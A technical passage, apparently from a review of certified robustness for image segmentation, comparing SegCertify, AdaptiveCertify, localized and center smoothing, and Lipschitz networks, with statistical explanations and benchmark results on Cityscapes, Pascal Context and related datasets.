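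This proof supports a slightly weaker claim than the theorem. Cohen and colleagues' result guarantees that the leading class keeps more than half of the vote at x + δ, but not more than τ. For example, if a pixel's leading class has a share of 0.76 when τ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, a perturbation of norm 0.1 could reduce that share to about 0.62. The leading class would be the same, but a model that abstains below 0.75 would now abstain. An attacker within the radius therefore can't replace a certified label with a different one, but may be able to remove it. Only pixels with a share above about 0.91 are sure to stay above 0.75 throughout the radius. Anani and colleagues restate the guarantee as an equality between the outputs at x and x + δ, which has the same gap.

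In practice, the guarantee is useful when a deployed system receives an image that someone may already have altered. The system runs SegCertify on that image, and if the alteration was smaller than R, every label that SegCertify returns is also the leading class on the original image.

The argument so far assumes that the true vote shares are known. For the sampled version, Fischer and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, every pixel that SegCertify labels belongs to I. A labelled pixel outside I would be a false positive of the test in step 3, and the correction in step 4 limits the chance of even one false positive to α. The guarantee does not limit how many pixels in I are left unlabelled, so a procedure that always abstained would satisfy it too. The confidence level applies to one image at a time. Over a test set of 100 images with α = 0.001, the chance that at least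 one image contains a false certificate could be as high as 10%.

### What two million tests require

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. The simplest way to limit it, the Bonferroni correction, divides α by the number of tests. For a full-size Cityscapes image, this gives 0.001 / 2,097,152, or about 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each pixel.

With 100 copies and τ = 0.75, a pixel needs at least 98 matching copies to reach this level. Testing one pixel alone at α = 0.001 would require only 89. So a pixel with 90 matching copies gets no certificate, even though its observed share is far above 75%.

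A higher threshold τ requires more copies. The smallest possible p-value is τⁿ, reached when all n copies agree, and SegCertify can certify a pixel only if its p-value is no larger than the corrected level. The table gives the smallest n for which τⁿ is small enough. With fewer copies, SegCertify can't certify even a pixel that gets the same label in every copy.

| τ | Radius at σ = 0.25 | One pixel | Full Cityscapes image |
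|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 25 | 75 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 66 | 204 |
| 0.95 | 0.41 | 135 | 419 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 688 | 2,136 |

Testing two million pixels takes only about three times as many copies as testing one, because the number of copies needed grows with the logarithm of the number of pixels. This is the main reason the method scales to large images. The correction adds many more copies for pixels that are fairly stable than for pixels that are almost perfectly stable.

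The same calculation explains a sudden drop in the published results. Fischer and colleagues used 300 copies at quarter scale and raised τ step by step. Certified accuracy fell very gradually up to τ = 0.92, then collapsed. Solving τ³⁰⁰ = 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ gives τ = 0.931, and above this value no pixel can pass, whatever the network predicts. The collapse is due to the sample size, so more copies would move it to a higher threshold.

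SegCertify normally uses the Holm correction, which is never stricter than Bonferroni. The correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/N, the next with α/(N − 1), and so on up to α/1. It stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold, and SegCertify abstains on that pixel and all later ones in the sorted order.

To see why this is safe, suppose the guessed classes of m pixels have shares no higher than τ. When the procedure reaches the first of these pixels, it has passed at most N − m others, so it is still dividing α by at least m. The pixel therefore passes only if its p-value is α/m or less. The chance that any of the m pixels has such a small p-value is at most m × α/m, which is α. The pixels are not independent, because the same noisy copies supply the votes for all of them, but the argument does not require independence.

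Holm's advantage over Bonferroni is small here. At n = 100 and τ = 0.75, pixels with 97 matching copies pass only after about 77% of the image has passed, and pixels with 96 only after about 97% has. On full-size Cityscapes images at σ = 0.25, replacing Holm with Bonferroni increased abstentions by 0.16 percentage points. At σ = 0.5, where SegCertify abstained on 40% of pixels, the difference was 0.01 points. The largest effect, 1.7 points, came from a version that combines several input scales. Holm doesn't reduce the minimum numbers of copies in the table, because its first comparison is the same as Bonferroni's.

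A user who can tolerate a few false certificates could relax the requirement much further. Fischer and colleagues describe a variant that limits the probability of k or more false certificates instead of one or more. Testing each pixel at kα/N gives at most kα false certificates on average, so the probability of k or more is at most α. Allowing one false certificate per thousand pixels would raise the level for each pixel in a Cityscapes image to about 10⁻⁶, and 94 matching copies out of 100 would be enough to certify it. In simulations with a million components, allowing even one error greatly increased the share that SegCertify certified. The main experiments do not use this variant, so their guarantees cover every labelled pixel.

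### How many abstentions come from the test?

SegCertify may abstain on a pixel because its true vote share is below τ or because there were too few copies to show that it is above τ. With few copies, this can happen even when the true share is well above τ. With 100 copies, at least 98 must match, so a pixel with a true share of 95% passes only about 12% of the time. With 1,000 copies, about 83% would have to match, and the same pixel would almost always pass.

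In the simulation, SegCertify certified fewer components as γ rose towards 0.1, although nearly all components were still above the threshold of 0.75. Fischer and colleagues attribute this to wrong guesses from the first sample. That seems unlikely, since the sample had 100 copies and on average 90% of them gave the right class. A more plausible cause is the Bonferroni correction, which makes the test stricter. With 100 components, each needs 93 of 100 copies to match, which happens only about a fifth of the time when each copy has a 90% chance of matching. Increasing both samples to 1,000 copies removed the problem, but because both changed together, the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

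### Results on Cityscapes and Pascal Context

Fischer and colleagues used HRNetV2, a segmentation network that keeps a high-resolution representation of the image throughout. They trained it on images with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25 and certified 100 images from each dataset. They also varied the input scale. At half scale, for example, they halved the width and height of the noisy image, ran the network on the smaller image, and enlarged the result. They added the noise before shrinking the image, so the shrinking is part of the base model. The theorem holds for any base model, and the radius still refers to perturbations of the full-size image.

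The table gives pixel accuracy and mIoU on Cityscapes with τ = 0.75 and 100 copies. The column without smoothing shows results for the noise-trained network alone.

| Input scale | No smoothing | σ = 0.25, R = 0.17 | σ = 0.33, R = 0.22 | σ = 0.5, R = 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 87%, 0.42 | 84%, 0.43 | 84%, 0.44 | 82%, 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 89%, 0.51 | 88%, 0.54 | 87%, 0.54 | 86%, 0.54 |
| 0.75 | 90%, 0.59 | 88%, 0.57 | 86%, 0.56 | 64%, 0.27 |
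| 1.0 | 91%, 0.57 | 88%, 0.59 | 78%, 0.43 | 34%, 0.06 |

At σ = 0.25, image scale hardly affects accuracy, and full-size images give the best mIoU. At σ = 0.5, accuracy is 34% at full scale, 86% at half scale and 82% at quarter scale. Fischer and colleagues explain that shrinking an image also denoises it, since averaging two-by-two blocks of pixels halves the noise.

The product of scale and σ, which is the noise that would remain after ideal averaging, predicts the results in the table well. Certified accuracy is between 82% and 88% wherever the product is 0.25 or less, then falls to 78% at 0.33, 64% at 0.375 and 34% at 0.5. Since the network was trained at 0.25, this suggests that much of the drop comes from noise above the training level. Cohen and colleagues saw something similar with classifiers, where training below the smoothing noise level hurt more than training above it. Running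 a network trained at σ = 0.5 at full scale would help show whether this mismatch also explains the drop in segmentation.

Shrinking the image also removes detail, which lowers mIoU much more than accuracy. At quarter scale, a traffic sign 20 pixels wide becomes only five pixels wide. At σ = 0.25, going from full to quarter scale lowers accuracy by four points and mIoU from 0.59 to 0.43. Running the network at six scales, with mirrored copies, and averaging the results gave 88% accuracy and 0.57 mIoU, about the same as full scale alone.

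Raising τ is often a better way to increase the radius than raising σ. On full-size images, σ = 0.25 with τ = 0.90 and 300 copies gives a radius of 0.32, with 86% accuracy and an mIoU of 0.56. Keeping τ at 0.75 and doubling σ to 0.5 gives nearly the same radius, 0.34, but accuracy drops to 34%. The higher threshold reduces performance only slightly because the test was already strict. With 100 copies, τ = 0.75 requires 98% of them to agree, while with 300 copies, τ = 0.90 requires 99%. At half scale, the network remains accurate when both σ and τ are raised. With σ = 0.5, τ = 0.95 and 500 copies, the radius is 0.82, with 82% accuracy, an mIoU of 0.49 and abstention on 16% of pixels.

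Pascal Context is much harder, with 59 classes and images of only 480 by 480 pixels. At σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, SegCertify's accuracy was 55% at full scale, 48% at half scale and 33% at quarter scale, with mIoU of 0.22, 0.16 and 0.08. Shrinking small images hurts more because they have less detail to begin with. Shrinking still helped at σ = 0.5, where accuracy was 36% at half scale and 17% at full scale.

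On full-size Pascal Context images, SegCertify reached a certified accuracy of 55%, higher than the 53% that the noise-trained network scored without smoothing, even though SegCertify abstained on 22% of pixels. Abstaining can't make any pixel correct, so smoothing must have corrected some labels. The majority vote may remove occasional errors, and the network may label noisy images better than clean ones because it was trained on them.

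### What noise training costs

Much of the loss in accuracy occurs before certification. An ordinary HRNetV2 labels 97% of pixels correctly on full-size Cityscapes images, with an mIoU of 0.81. The noise-trained version labels 91% correctly, with an mIoU of 0.57. Noise training therefore lowers accuracy by six points, twice as much as the voting and abstention that follow.

On Pascal Context, noise training reduces accuracy from 77% to 53% and mIoU from 0.42 to 0.18, even though Fischer and colleagues doubled the number of training epochs for this dataset. Noise hides much of the detail in the training images, and the network seems to lose some of its ability to use that detail when it is present.

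Fischer and colleagues recovered a little of the lost mIoU with consistency regularization, which penalizes the network for giving different outputs for different noisy versions of the same image. On full-size Cityscapes images, it raised the noise-trained network's mIoU from 0.57 to 0.62 and the certified mIoU at σ = 0.25 from 0.59 to 0.63, while certified accuracy stayed at 88%. At quarter scale, the results were slightly worse than with ordinary noise training. The improved network's mIoU is still far below the ordinary network's 0.81, and a method that could certify the ordinary network without retraining it might recover some of the difference.

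### Point clouds

SegCertify also works on components other than pixels. Fischer and colleagues applied it to ShapeNet, a collection of 3D models where the task is to assign each of 2,048 surface points to a part of the object. Ordinary networks were about 90% accurate. A network trained at σ = 0.25 was 81% accurate, and SegCertify certified correct labels for 62% of points with τ = 0.75 and 1,000 copies. When the network also received the direction of the surface at each point, the certified figure rose to 78%. The noise did not alter these directions, however, so the certificate covers only changes in position.

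The gap between base and certified accuracy is wider for point clouds than for photographs. Noise can move a point from one part of an object to another, where a different label would be correct, so the votes vary in a way that better training can't remove. Fischer and colleagues also certified 69% of points against rotations of up to about five degrees by adding random rotations instead of random displacements.

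### One perturbation against many pixels

SegCertify treats each pixel as if an attacker could choose a separate perturbation for it. But the attacker must choose one perturbation for the whole image, and any part of the norm used to change the left side is unavailable for the right. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, therefore call SegCertify's count of certified pixels a naïve collective certificate. The count is valid, but more labels may survive any single attack than the count guarantees.

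Taking the shared perturbation into account doesn't help if every label is computed with the same noise. Each certificate then covers a ball around the image, and a perturbation longer than the largest radius is outside all the balls, whatever its direction. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore divide the image into a grid and use different noise for each cell's labels, with little noise near the cell and more farther away. Each certificate then allows large changes in distant parts of the image but only small ones close by. A linear program finds how an attacker could best divide a limited perturbation among the cells, which gives a lower bound on the number of labels that stay the same.

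The test used 100 Pascal VOC images, a common segmentation network called U-Net, and a grid of 15 cells. With noise levels from 0.15 to 1.0, the largest certified radius was 0.45 when the certificates were counted separately and 1.15 when they were combined. When both methods used 10,240 copies per pixel, one local setting had an mIoU 6.1 points higher than SegCertify at σ = 0.1 and a slightly larger average radius.

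But each cell needs its own set of noisy copies, so the local method ran the network 15 times as often. With the same total number of copies, SegCertify did better over most of the range, and the local method was ahead only for some of the more accurate models. The benefit also depends on each label being determined mainly by nearby pixels, but Fischer and colleagues had already noted that modern segmentation networks commonly use information from the whole image.

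## Can a certificate cover more of the image?

SegCertify leaves some pixels unlabelled even at the fairly low noise level of σ = 0.25. Anani and colleagues measured where these pixels lie on the first 100 images of four datasets: Cityscapes, Pascal Context, ACDC (street scenes in fog, rain, snow and at night, with the same 19 classes as Cityscapes) and COCO-Stuff-10K (varied scenes with 171 classes). They counted a pixel as a boundary pixel if it lay in a narrow band around a change of label in the correct segmentation. The table gives the share of pixels on which SegCertify abstained, with τ = 0.75.

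| Dataset | Boundary pixels | Other pixels | All pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 19.3% | 5.1% | 7.3% |
| ACDC | 35.0% | 20.2% | 21.8% |
| Pascal Context | 26.8% | 20.0% | 20.6% |
| COCO-Stuff-10K | 26.4% | 20.5% | 21.7% |

On Cityscapes, abstention is nearly four times as common at boundaries as elsewhere. Noise blurs the position of an edge, so a pixel beside it gets one object's label on some noisy copies and the neighbouring object's label on others. But boundaries cover such a small area that most abstentions occur away from them, where the network doesn't classify the object consistently across noisy copies. The Cityscapes figures imply that boundary pixels make up about 15% of the image and about 40% of the abstentions. On ACDC, they make up about 11% of the image and only 17% of the abstentions.

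The classes the network switches between are often related. On COCO-Stuff-10K, common combinations were clouds with other sky, and dirt with grass, gravel and sand. On Pascal Context, the network often switched between floor and ground. Other combinations are less alike, such as building and person on Cityscapes, which may be next to each other in many images.

### Certifying a coarser label

If a pixel's votes are split between car and truck, they may still support the label "vehicle". AdaptiveCertify, by Anani and colleagues, can then certify this less specific label where SegCertify would abstain. It needs a class hierarchy that a person defines in advance. In the Cityscapes hierarchy, a bus is a vehicle at the next level up and a dynamic obstacle at the level above that. Some classes, such as road, have no coarser version.

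1. Run the network on a few noisy copies (10 in the experiments) and average the probabilities it gives to each class at each pixel.
2. Calculate the gap between the two most probable classes. The smaller the gap, the coarser the level at which the pixel will be tested.
3. Take the most probable class and replace it with its ancestor at the chosen level. This is the guess for the pixel.
4. Run the network on fresh noisy copies, convert every label to its ancestor at the same level, and count how many match the guess.
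5. Apply the binomial test and the multiple-testing correction as in SegCertify, then certify the guess or abstain.

The certified radius is the same as in SegCertify.

Suppose the network labels a pixel as car on 61 of 100 fresh copies, truck on 38 and road on one. On a full-size Cityscapes image with τ = 0.75, a label needs at least 98 matching copies. SegCertify therefore abstains, but the coarser label "vehicle" has 99 and passes. Moving to a coarser level cannot lower the count, because every vote for car is also a vote for vehicle. With the same copies and initial guess, AdaptiveCertify never abstains on more pixels than SegCertify.

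The method has to choose the level using separate copies, for the same reason that SegCertify uses separate copies for its initial guess. If the method tried car, vehicle and each coarser level on the same copies and kept the first label that passed, every pixel would have several chances to pass by luck. With the four levels of the Cityscapes hierarchy, the probability of at least one false certificate in an image could then be as high as 4α instead of α.

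A stricter correction could also solve this. Dividing α by four times the number of pixels would allow a test at every level, and with 100 copies it would raise the required number of matches from 98 to 99. AdaptiveCertify doesn't need the stricter correction because it tests each pixel only once, but it can choose the wrong level. For example, a pixel assigned to "vehicle" gets that label even if the network returns "car" on all the fresh copies.

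### How much is a coarse label worth?

Certified pixel accuracy would reward a method for labelling everything at the coarsest level. Anani and colleagues therefore introduced certified information gain (CIG), which gives partial credit for coarse labels. Let K be the number of fine classes in the dataset and G the number of fine classes that a certified label covers. A pixel with a correct certified label scores

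1 − log G / log K.

An abstention or a wrong label scores zero, and the CIG of an image is the average over its pixels. A fine label has G = 1 and scores 1, so SegCertify's CIG equals its certified pixel accuracy.

Suppose a dataset has 19 classes, and "vehicle" covers six of them. A pixel that shows a car scores 1 if the method certifies it as "car", and 1 − log 6 / log 19, or 0.39, if the method certifies it only as "vehicle". Testing for "vehicle" instead of "car" is then worthwhile only if the chance of correctly certifying "car" is less than 39% of the chance of correctly certifying "vehicle".

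The CIG score depends on the number of classes in the dataset. The same six-class label would score 0.65 among the 171 classes of COCO-Stuff-10K, because it rules out many more alternatives. Gains in CIG are therefore not directly comparable between datasets.

The next table compares the two methods on 200 images from each dataset, using 100 noisy copies and τ = 0.75. In each cell, the first figure is for SegCertify and the second for AdaptiveCertify.

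| Dataset | CIG, σ = 0.25 | Abstention, σ = 0.25 | CIG, σ = 0.5 | Abstention, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 0.89, 0.90 | 7%, 5% | 0.41, 0.44 | 26%, 15% |
| ACDC | 0.67, 0.68 | 21%, 16% | 0.25, 0.27 | 26%, 18% |
| Pascal Context | 0.57, 0.58 | 20%, 16% | 0.15, 0.16 | 41%, 36% |
| COCO-Stuff-10K | 0.58, 0.60 | 20%, 13% | 0.31, 0.35 | 45%, 32% |

At σ = 0.25, AdaptiveCertify labels an additional 2% to 7% of pixels, but CIG rises by only 0.01 or 0.02. Some of the new labels are wrong, the correct ones count for partial credit, and some pixels that SegCertify would have certified at the finest level now have a coarser label. CIG also rises little at boundaries. On Cityscapes, abstention there falls from 19.3% to 13.7%, while CIG goes from 0.71 to 0.72.

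Rare classes benefit more. When every class has equal weight, abstention on ACDC falls from 37% to 29%, and on COCO-Stuff-10K from 28% to 20%. The largest change for a single class is for toasters, whose share of certified pixels rises by 65 percentage points.

The comparison somewhat favours AdaptiveCertify because Anani and colleagues chose its cut-offs for the probability gap by searching for the highest CIG on the first 100 test images, which are also used in the evaluation. The advantage is probably small because there are only a few cut-offs to tune, but the gains in CIG are also small. This tuning doesn't affect the direction of the change in abstention, which follows from how the method works.

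A low abstention rate isn't always a good sign either, because the certified labels can be wrong. At σ = 0.5 on Cityscapes, SegCertify labels 74% of pixels, but only 41% of all pixels get the correct label, so about a third of the image has a wrong certified label. A coarser label can fix this only if the wrong class and the right one share an ancestor in the class hierarchy.

### What the coarse label leaves out

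A certificate for "vehicle" still allows an attacker to change the predicted label from car to truck. For some purposes this is harmless. Anani and colleagues argue that a self-driving car is better off knowing whether a region is drivable than having no label for it. But their hierarchy also groups buildings and people under "obstacle", and a driving system might need to treat them very differently. CIG doesn't capture this because it counts the classes a label covers, regardless of which ones they are. Whoever designs the hierarchy has to decide which confusions are acceptable.

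Anani and colleagues also tested every pixel at the same level of the hierarchy, on Cityscapes and ACDC. The coarser the level, the more pixels they could certify and the lower the CIG. AdaptiveCertify had the highest CIG, though it certified fewer pixels than any version that used a coarse level throughout. So choosing the level for each pixel preserves information that a uniformly coarse labelling would discard.

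### One attacker, one perturbation

Collective certificates use the fact that the same perturbation applies to all pixels. Suppose the labels of two distant pixels depend on separate parts of the image, and each could flip only if its part changes by at least 0.3 in norm. If an attacker has a budget of 0.4, certifying each pixel separately guarantees neither label. But the squares of the changes add up, so flipping both labels takes a norm of at least √(0.09 + 0.09), or about 0.42. This exceeds the budget, so at least one label must stay the same.

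This guarantee is weaker than SegCertify's in that it doesn't identify which labels will stay the same. It can show that 90% of an image's labels will stay the same under any attack of a given size, but it can't show that a particular pedestrian's labels are among them.

*Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023; originally published in 2021) presents the first certificate of this kind and applies it to graphs instead of images. In one of the datasets, Citeseer, citations connect 2,110 documents, and a network assigns each document to one of six classes. To label a document, the network uses only the attributes of that document and of documents up to two links away. This neighbourhood is the document's receptive field, and no change outside it can affect the label.

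The attacker may change up to r attributes anywhere in the graph. For each document, an ordinary certificate gives p, the smallest number of changes that might alter its label. An optimization program then searches for the way to distribute the r changes that loses the most documents, counting a document as lost only if at least p changes fall within its receptive field. The other documents are guaranteed to keep their labels, with whatever certainty the individual certificates provide.

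Finding the exact optimum is slow for large graphs because the changes have to be whole numbers. The certificate therefore allows fractional changes, which turns the problem into a linear program that can be solved quickly. This gives the modeled attacker more freedom than a real attacker has, so the number of certified labels can only go down and the guarantee remains valid.

On Citeseer, this raised the average certified number of attribute deletions from 7 to 351. The average covers attacks of all sizes, weighted by the share of labels certified at each size, so it doesn't mean every label survives 351 deletions. The large improvement comes from the structure of the graph. Most documents are far apart, so an attacker who concentrates on one neighbourhood doesn't affect the others.

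Schuchardt and colleagues note that without such locality, their method does no better than counting the individual certificates. This is a serious obstacle for segmentation, where a label can depend on the entire image. Massena and colleagues have since applied a similar budget argument to networks designed to limit how quickly their outputs can change as the input changes.

### Using noise to create locality

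Localized smoothing, the method from the end of the previous section, doesn't require a strict receptive field. Because it uses less noise near a label's own pixel than farther away, each certificate depends on where the perturbation falls. If δᵢ is the change in the i-th input value, sᵢ is the noise level there and p is the label's vote share, the label is safe as long as

Σ δᵢ² / sᵢ² < (Φ⁻¹(p))².

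If all the noise levels are equal, this reduces to the usual condition that the norm of δ is below σ × Φ⁻¹(p). If they differ, a change in a noisy region counts less than an equally large change in a less noisy one, so the certificate covers an ellipsoid instead of a ball.

An image split into two halves shows the benefit. For labels on the left, the noise level is 0.2 on the left and 1.0 on the right, and for labels on the right it is the reverse. Every label has a vote share of 84%, so Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1. An attacker can get past the certificates for the left labels with a change of norm 0.2 concentrated on that side, but this uses only 4% of the allowance for the right labels. The smallest change that gets past the certificates on both sides is divided equally between the halves and has a norm of about 0.28. Below that, at least one half of the image keeps all its labels. With a uniform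 noise level of 0.2 and the same vote shares, a change of norm 0.2 would get past all the certificates at once.

For a real image, the linear program does the same with the squared change in each cell. On Cityscapes it would need millions of variables if it treated every pixel separately. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore group the pixels by cell and sort the pixels' certificates into a fixed number of strength levels, so the size of the program doesn't depend on the resolution.

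### Networks that use the whole image

A certificate from a method built on locality is valid for any network, including modern segmentation networks that use global context, because the votes already include the effect of heavy noise in distant regions. But if a network needs those regions, its votes will be unstable when noise hides them, and its certificates will be weak.

Schuchardt and colleagues reply that a network can have access to the whole image and still rely mostly on a small part of it, which they call soft locality. They cite research on convolutional networks, which often depend mainly on a small region around each pixel. Transformers may also concentrate on a few parts of the input, but these parts aren't necessarily nearby. If they aren't, a grid based on distance would be the wrong choice.

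Their experiments give limited support to this reply. They first made a U-Net strictly local by cutting each image into four quarters and segmenting each quarter with the others blacked out. Localized smoothing then matched SegCertify's mIoU and increased the average certified radius by up to "22.4 p.p.", which presumably means 0.224. That would be a large gain, since the average radius for an ordinary U-Net with σ = 0.1 was 0.24. However, both methods used this local network, so the comparison doesn't show how much cutting up the images reduces accuracy.

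Localized smoothing did worse on DeepLabv3, a network designed to take in more context, than on the ordinary U-Net, for which the results in the previous section were mixed. In a test on 50 Cityscapes images with a grid of 24 cells, it gave stronger certificates than SegCertify only for models with an mIoU below 0.21, which are too inaccurate to be of much practical use, even when it had 24 times as many copies. When both methods had the same total number of copies, it gave stronger certificates only for models with an mIoU below 0.11.

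Schuchardt and colleagues offer three possible explanations. DeepLabv3 may be less local than U-Net, distance may be a poor guide to which regions matter for its predictions, or the difference may come from training. They trained DeepLabv3 with uniform noise to save computation, but trained the U-Net with the same uneven noise they used for certification. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, so better training might still help. On present evidence, though, the objection holds for the more context-dependent network, and the researchers call for more local models.

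### Center smoothing

Another approach is to certify the segmentation as a whole and accept that some of it may change. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) guarantees that no perturbation up to a chosen norm ε can move the output by more than a certain distance. The user chooses the distance measure. For the outline of an object, a natural choice is the Jaccard distance (1 − IoU), which is 0 for two identical regions and 1 for two that don't overlap.

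A majority vote over whole segmentations fails because hardly any two are identical. Center smoothing only requires them to be close together. It runs the network on many noisy copies of the image and looks for the smallest ball, under the chosen distance, that contains at least half of the outputs. The center of this ball is the smoothed output.

To certify it, the method finds a radius r around the centre that is large enough to contain more than half of the outputs even after the worst perturbation. By Cohen and colleagues' bound, this holds if the ball contains more than a share Φ(ε/σ) of the outputs before the perturbation. For ε = σ the share is 84%, and for ε = 2σ it is 98%. (In practice both are slightly higher, to allow for sampling error.)

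Suppose an attacker perturbs the image. The ball around the old centre still contains more than half of the new outputs. The ball around the new centre is the smallest that contains at least half of them, so its radius is at most r. The two balls therefore share at least one output. That output is within r of both centres, so the centres are at most 2r apart.

Finding the smallest ball exactly can be computationally infeasible. Kumar and Goldstein instead choose the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. The ball around that output may have up to twice the radius of the smallest one, which weakens the guarantee from 2r to 3r.

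The factor of three matters a lot for small objects. For example, noise might often shift the outline of a square object sideways by two pixels. If the object is 100 pixels wide, the shift gives a Jaccard distance of 0.04. With r = 0.04, the certified distance is 0.12, so the IoU between the original and the attacked output is at least 0.88. If the object is only 10 pixels wide, the same shift gives a distance of 0.33, which triples to 1, so the certificate guarantees nothing about the overlap.

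Kumar and Goldstein tested the Jaccard version on face detection, where the output is a box around a face. With ε = 2σ, the median certified distance over 50 photographs stayed below 0.2 for perturbations of norm 0.1 to 0.5, so the box for an attacked image would typically overlap the original box with an IoU of at least 0.8. This is encouraging, but one box is a much simpler output than the segmentation of a street scene with many objects of different sizes and shapes.

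Center smoothing returns a complete segmentation without unlabelled pixels, but it can abstain on the whole image. Like a collective certificate, it doesn't show which pixels might change. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* raises this objection to certificates for explanation maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced a classifier. It argues that a single number for the whole image is hard to interpret and that a few unstable pixels can affect it disproportionately. Its method labels each pixel important or unimportant and, like SegCertify, certifies each pixel separately.

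Schuchardt and colleagues compared center smoothing with the other methods on their cut-up U-Net, using the number of changed labels as the distance. SegCertify and localized smoothing both offered better combinations of mIoU and certified radius than center smoothing. This may be partly because center smoothing doesn't use the votes for individual pixels. Suppose each noisy output differs from the centre on 5% of pixels, but in different places each time. Nearly every pixel then has a stable majority, and SegCertify can certify it with enough noisy copies, while center smoothing still has to allow for changes to 15% of the labels.

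## Can segmentation be certified without Gaussian noise?

SegCertify and the methods built on it need a network that can segment noisy images, and the noise lowers accuracy. A developer can avoid the noise by building a network whose outputs can change only by a limited amount for a given change in the input. Other methods take an existing network and use calculation or sampling to determine how its outputs respond to a whole set of perturbations. Printed patches that cover part of the scene require a different defence, because they change the image far more than any l2 certificate allows. The known defence uses masks instead of noise.

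### Lipschitz networks

A segmentation network computes a score for every class at every pixel and assigns each pixel the class with the highest score. The network is L-Lipschitz if perturbing the image by ε in norm changes the scores by at most L × ε in norm. With L = 1, a perturbation of norm 0.1 changes the scores of the whole image, taken together, by at most 0.1.

This gives every pixel a certified radius. If the margin is the gap between a pixel's highest and second-highest scores, the label cannot change under any perturbation with an l2 norm below

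R = margin / (√2 × L).

Suppose a pixel scores 0.3 higher for car than for truck, and L = 1. The smallest change in the scores that closes the gap lowers car by 0.15 and raises truck by 0.15, and its norm is √(0.15² + 0.15²), or about 0.21. Because L = 1, the image has to change by at least as much. This calculation takes a single run of the network and involves no confidence level. It also applies to the network itself, whereas a smoothing certificate applies only to the majority vote.

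Massena and colleagues combine these radii into a collective certificate. The limit of L × ε applies to the combined change in all pixels' scores, so the squared changes at individual pixels can sum to at most (L × ε)². To flip a set of pixels, an attacker needs a perturbation whose squared norm is at least the sum of their squared radii. The worst case is therefore easy to find by sorting the pixels from smallest to largest radius and adding up their squared radii until the next one would push the sum above ε².

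For example, suppose 100 pixels each have a radius of 0.1, and the attacker's perturbation can have a norm of at most 0.3. Flipping nine pixels requires a norm of at least √(9 × 0.01) = 0.3, and flipping ten requires at least 0.316. So at most nine can flip, and at least 91 keep their labels. The same sum also gives a lower bound on the norm needed to do a given amount of damage. Flipping half of these pixels would require a norm of at least 0.707.

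In a large image, this argument can give a high score even when the radii are very small. Suppose every pixel of a 1024 by 1024 image has a radius of 0.0005. A budget of 0.17 could then flip at most 340², or 115,600, of them, which is 11% of the image. The certificate would guarantee 89% of the labels even though each pixel's radius is 340 times smaller than the budget. An attacker could still use the whole budget on one small object.

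### Building the limit into the network

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of an existing network is NP-hard and infeasible in practice. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid upper bound, but it is usually too large to be useful. For example, if each of fifty layers can double a change, the bound is about 10¹⁵. Massena and colleagues therefore constrain the weights during training so that each layer's constant is 1, which makes the product 1 as well. The constraints keep the weight matrices close to orthogonal, so a layer can rotate a signal but not amplify it.

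They applied this to DeepLabV3, a convolutional segmentation network. Wherever the network adds or joins branches, they scaled the result to keep it within the limit. They also replaced batch normalization, which rescales intermediate values and can amplify changes, with a layer that only centres the values. Standard attention layers are not Lipschitz, so the design excludes the usual transformers, including some of the most accurate segmentation networks.

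The Lipschitz constraints reduce accuracy even before certification. On Cityscapes, an unconstrained version of the network labelled 94.4% of pixels correctly, with an mIoU of 0.65. A Lipschitz version trained for accuracy reached 92.1% and 0.52. mIoU fell by 13 points and pixel accuracy by only 2.3, which suggests that the constraints hurt small or rare classes most.

That Lipschitz version's margins were also too small to certify anything useful. A network can satisfy L = 1 even if its scores barely differ between classes, so the training loss has to reward large margins. Massena and colleagues multiply the scores by a constant before computing the loss. A smaller constant pushes the network towards larger margins, which makes it more robust but less accurate. They gave up some accuracy for larger margins in the certified network, so its clean accuracy is probably below 92%. It must be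 at least 82%, because that share of labels is both correct and certified.

### Certified accuracy and actual attacks

On Cityscapes images of 1024 by 1024 pixels, the Lipschitz network had a certified accuracy of 81.8% at a norm of 0.1 and 77.3% at 0.17. SegCertify with an ordinary DeepLabV3 reached 83.1% with 80 noisy copies and 84.8% with 120, though it took hundreds of times longer. The two methods are close in accuracy, but the Lipschitz figure, like other collective certificates, doesn't show which labels are safe.

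With 60 copies, SegCertify reached only 53.5% and 38.9%. The 38.9% seems to be due mainly to the sample size. At a radius of 0.17, a test with 60 copies cannot certify any pixel in an image of this size unless σ is above 0.3, even if all the copies agree. Massena and colleagues had to use σ = 0.4, which hides much more of the image.

The overall count guarantees little for small objects, as the results for a single class show. The table gives the certified lower bound on the IoU of the "person" class on Cityscapes when an attacker uses the whole budget to hide people or add false ones.

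| Norm of the perturbation | Worst-case IoU for "person" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 0.32 |
| 0.025 | 0.21 |
| 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 |

For perturbations of norm 0.1, the certified pixel accuracy is 82%, but there is almost no guarantee that the network will find pedestrians. The guarantee is also weak on Kvasir-SEG, a collection of endoscopy images in which the network outlines polyps. The certificate could not rule out that a perturbation of norm 0.1 would make the network miss 61% of the polyp pixels on average, or 87% at norm 0.3.

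Real attacks may do less damage than these bounds allow. The calculation assumes an attacker can change the scores in any way within the limit, but many such changes correspond to no actual image. Massena and colleagues ran three attacks on 500 cat and dog photographs from the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset and kept the most damaging result for each photograph. Accuracy under attack was close to certified accuracy for small perturbations, and the gap widened as the perturbations grew. Some of this gap may be due to weak attacks.

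A second test on the same dataset shows that the Lipschitz bound accounts for part of the gap. Massena and colleagues ran SegCertify on the Lipschitz network, so both methods certified the same base model at a norm of 0.1. With more than 1,000 noisy copies, SegCertify certified more pixels than the Lipschitz bound did. Smoothing a network produces a different model, but the result still suggests that the original network is more robust than the Lipschitz bound can certify.

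### Tracking every possible output

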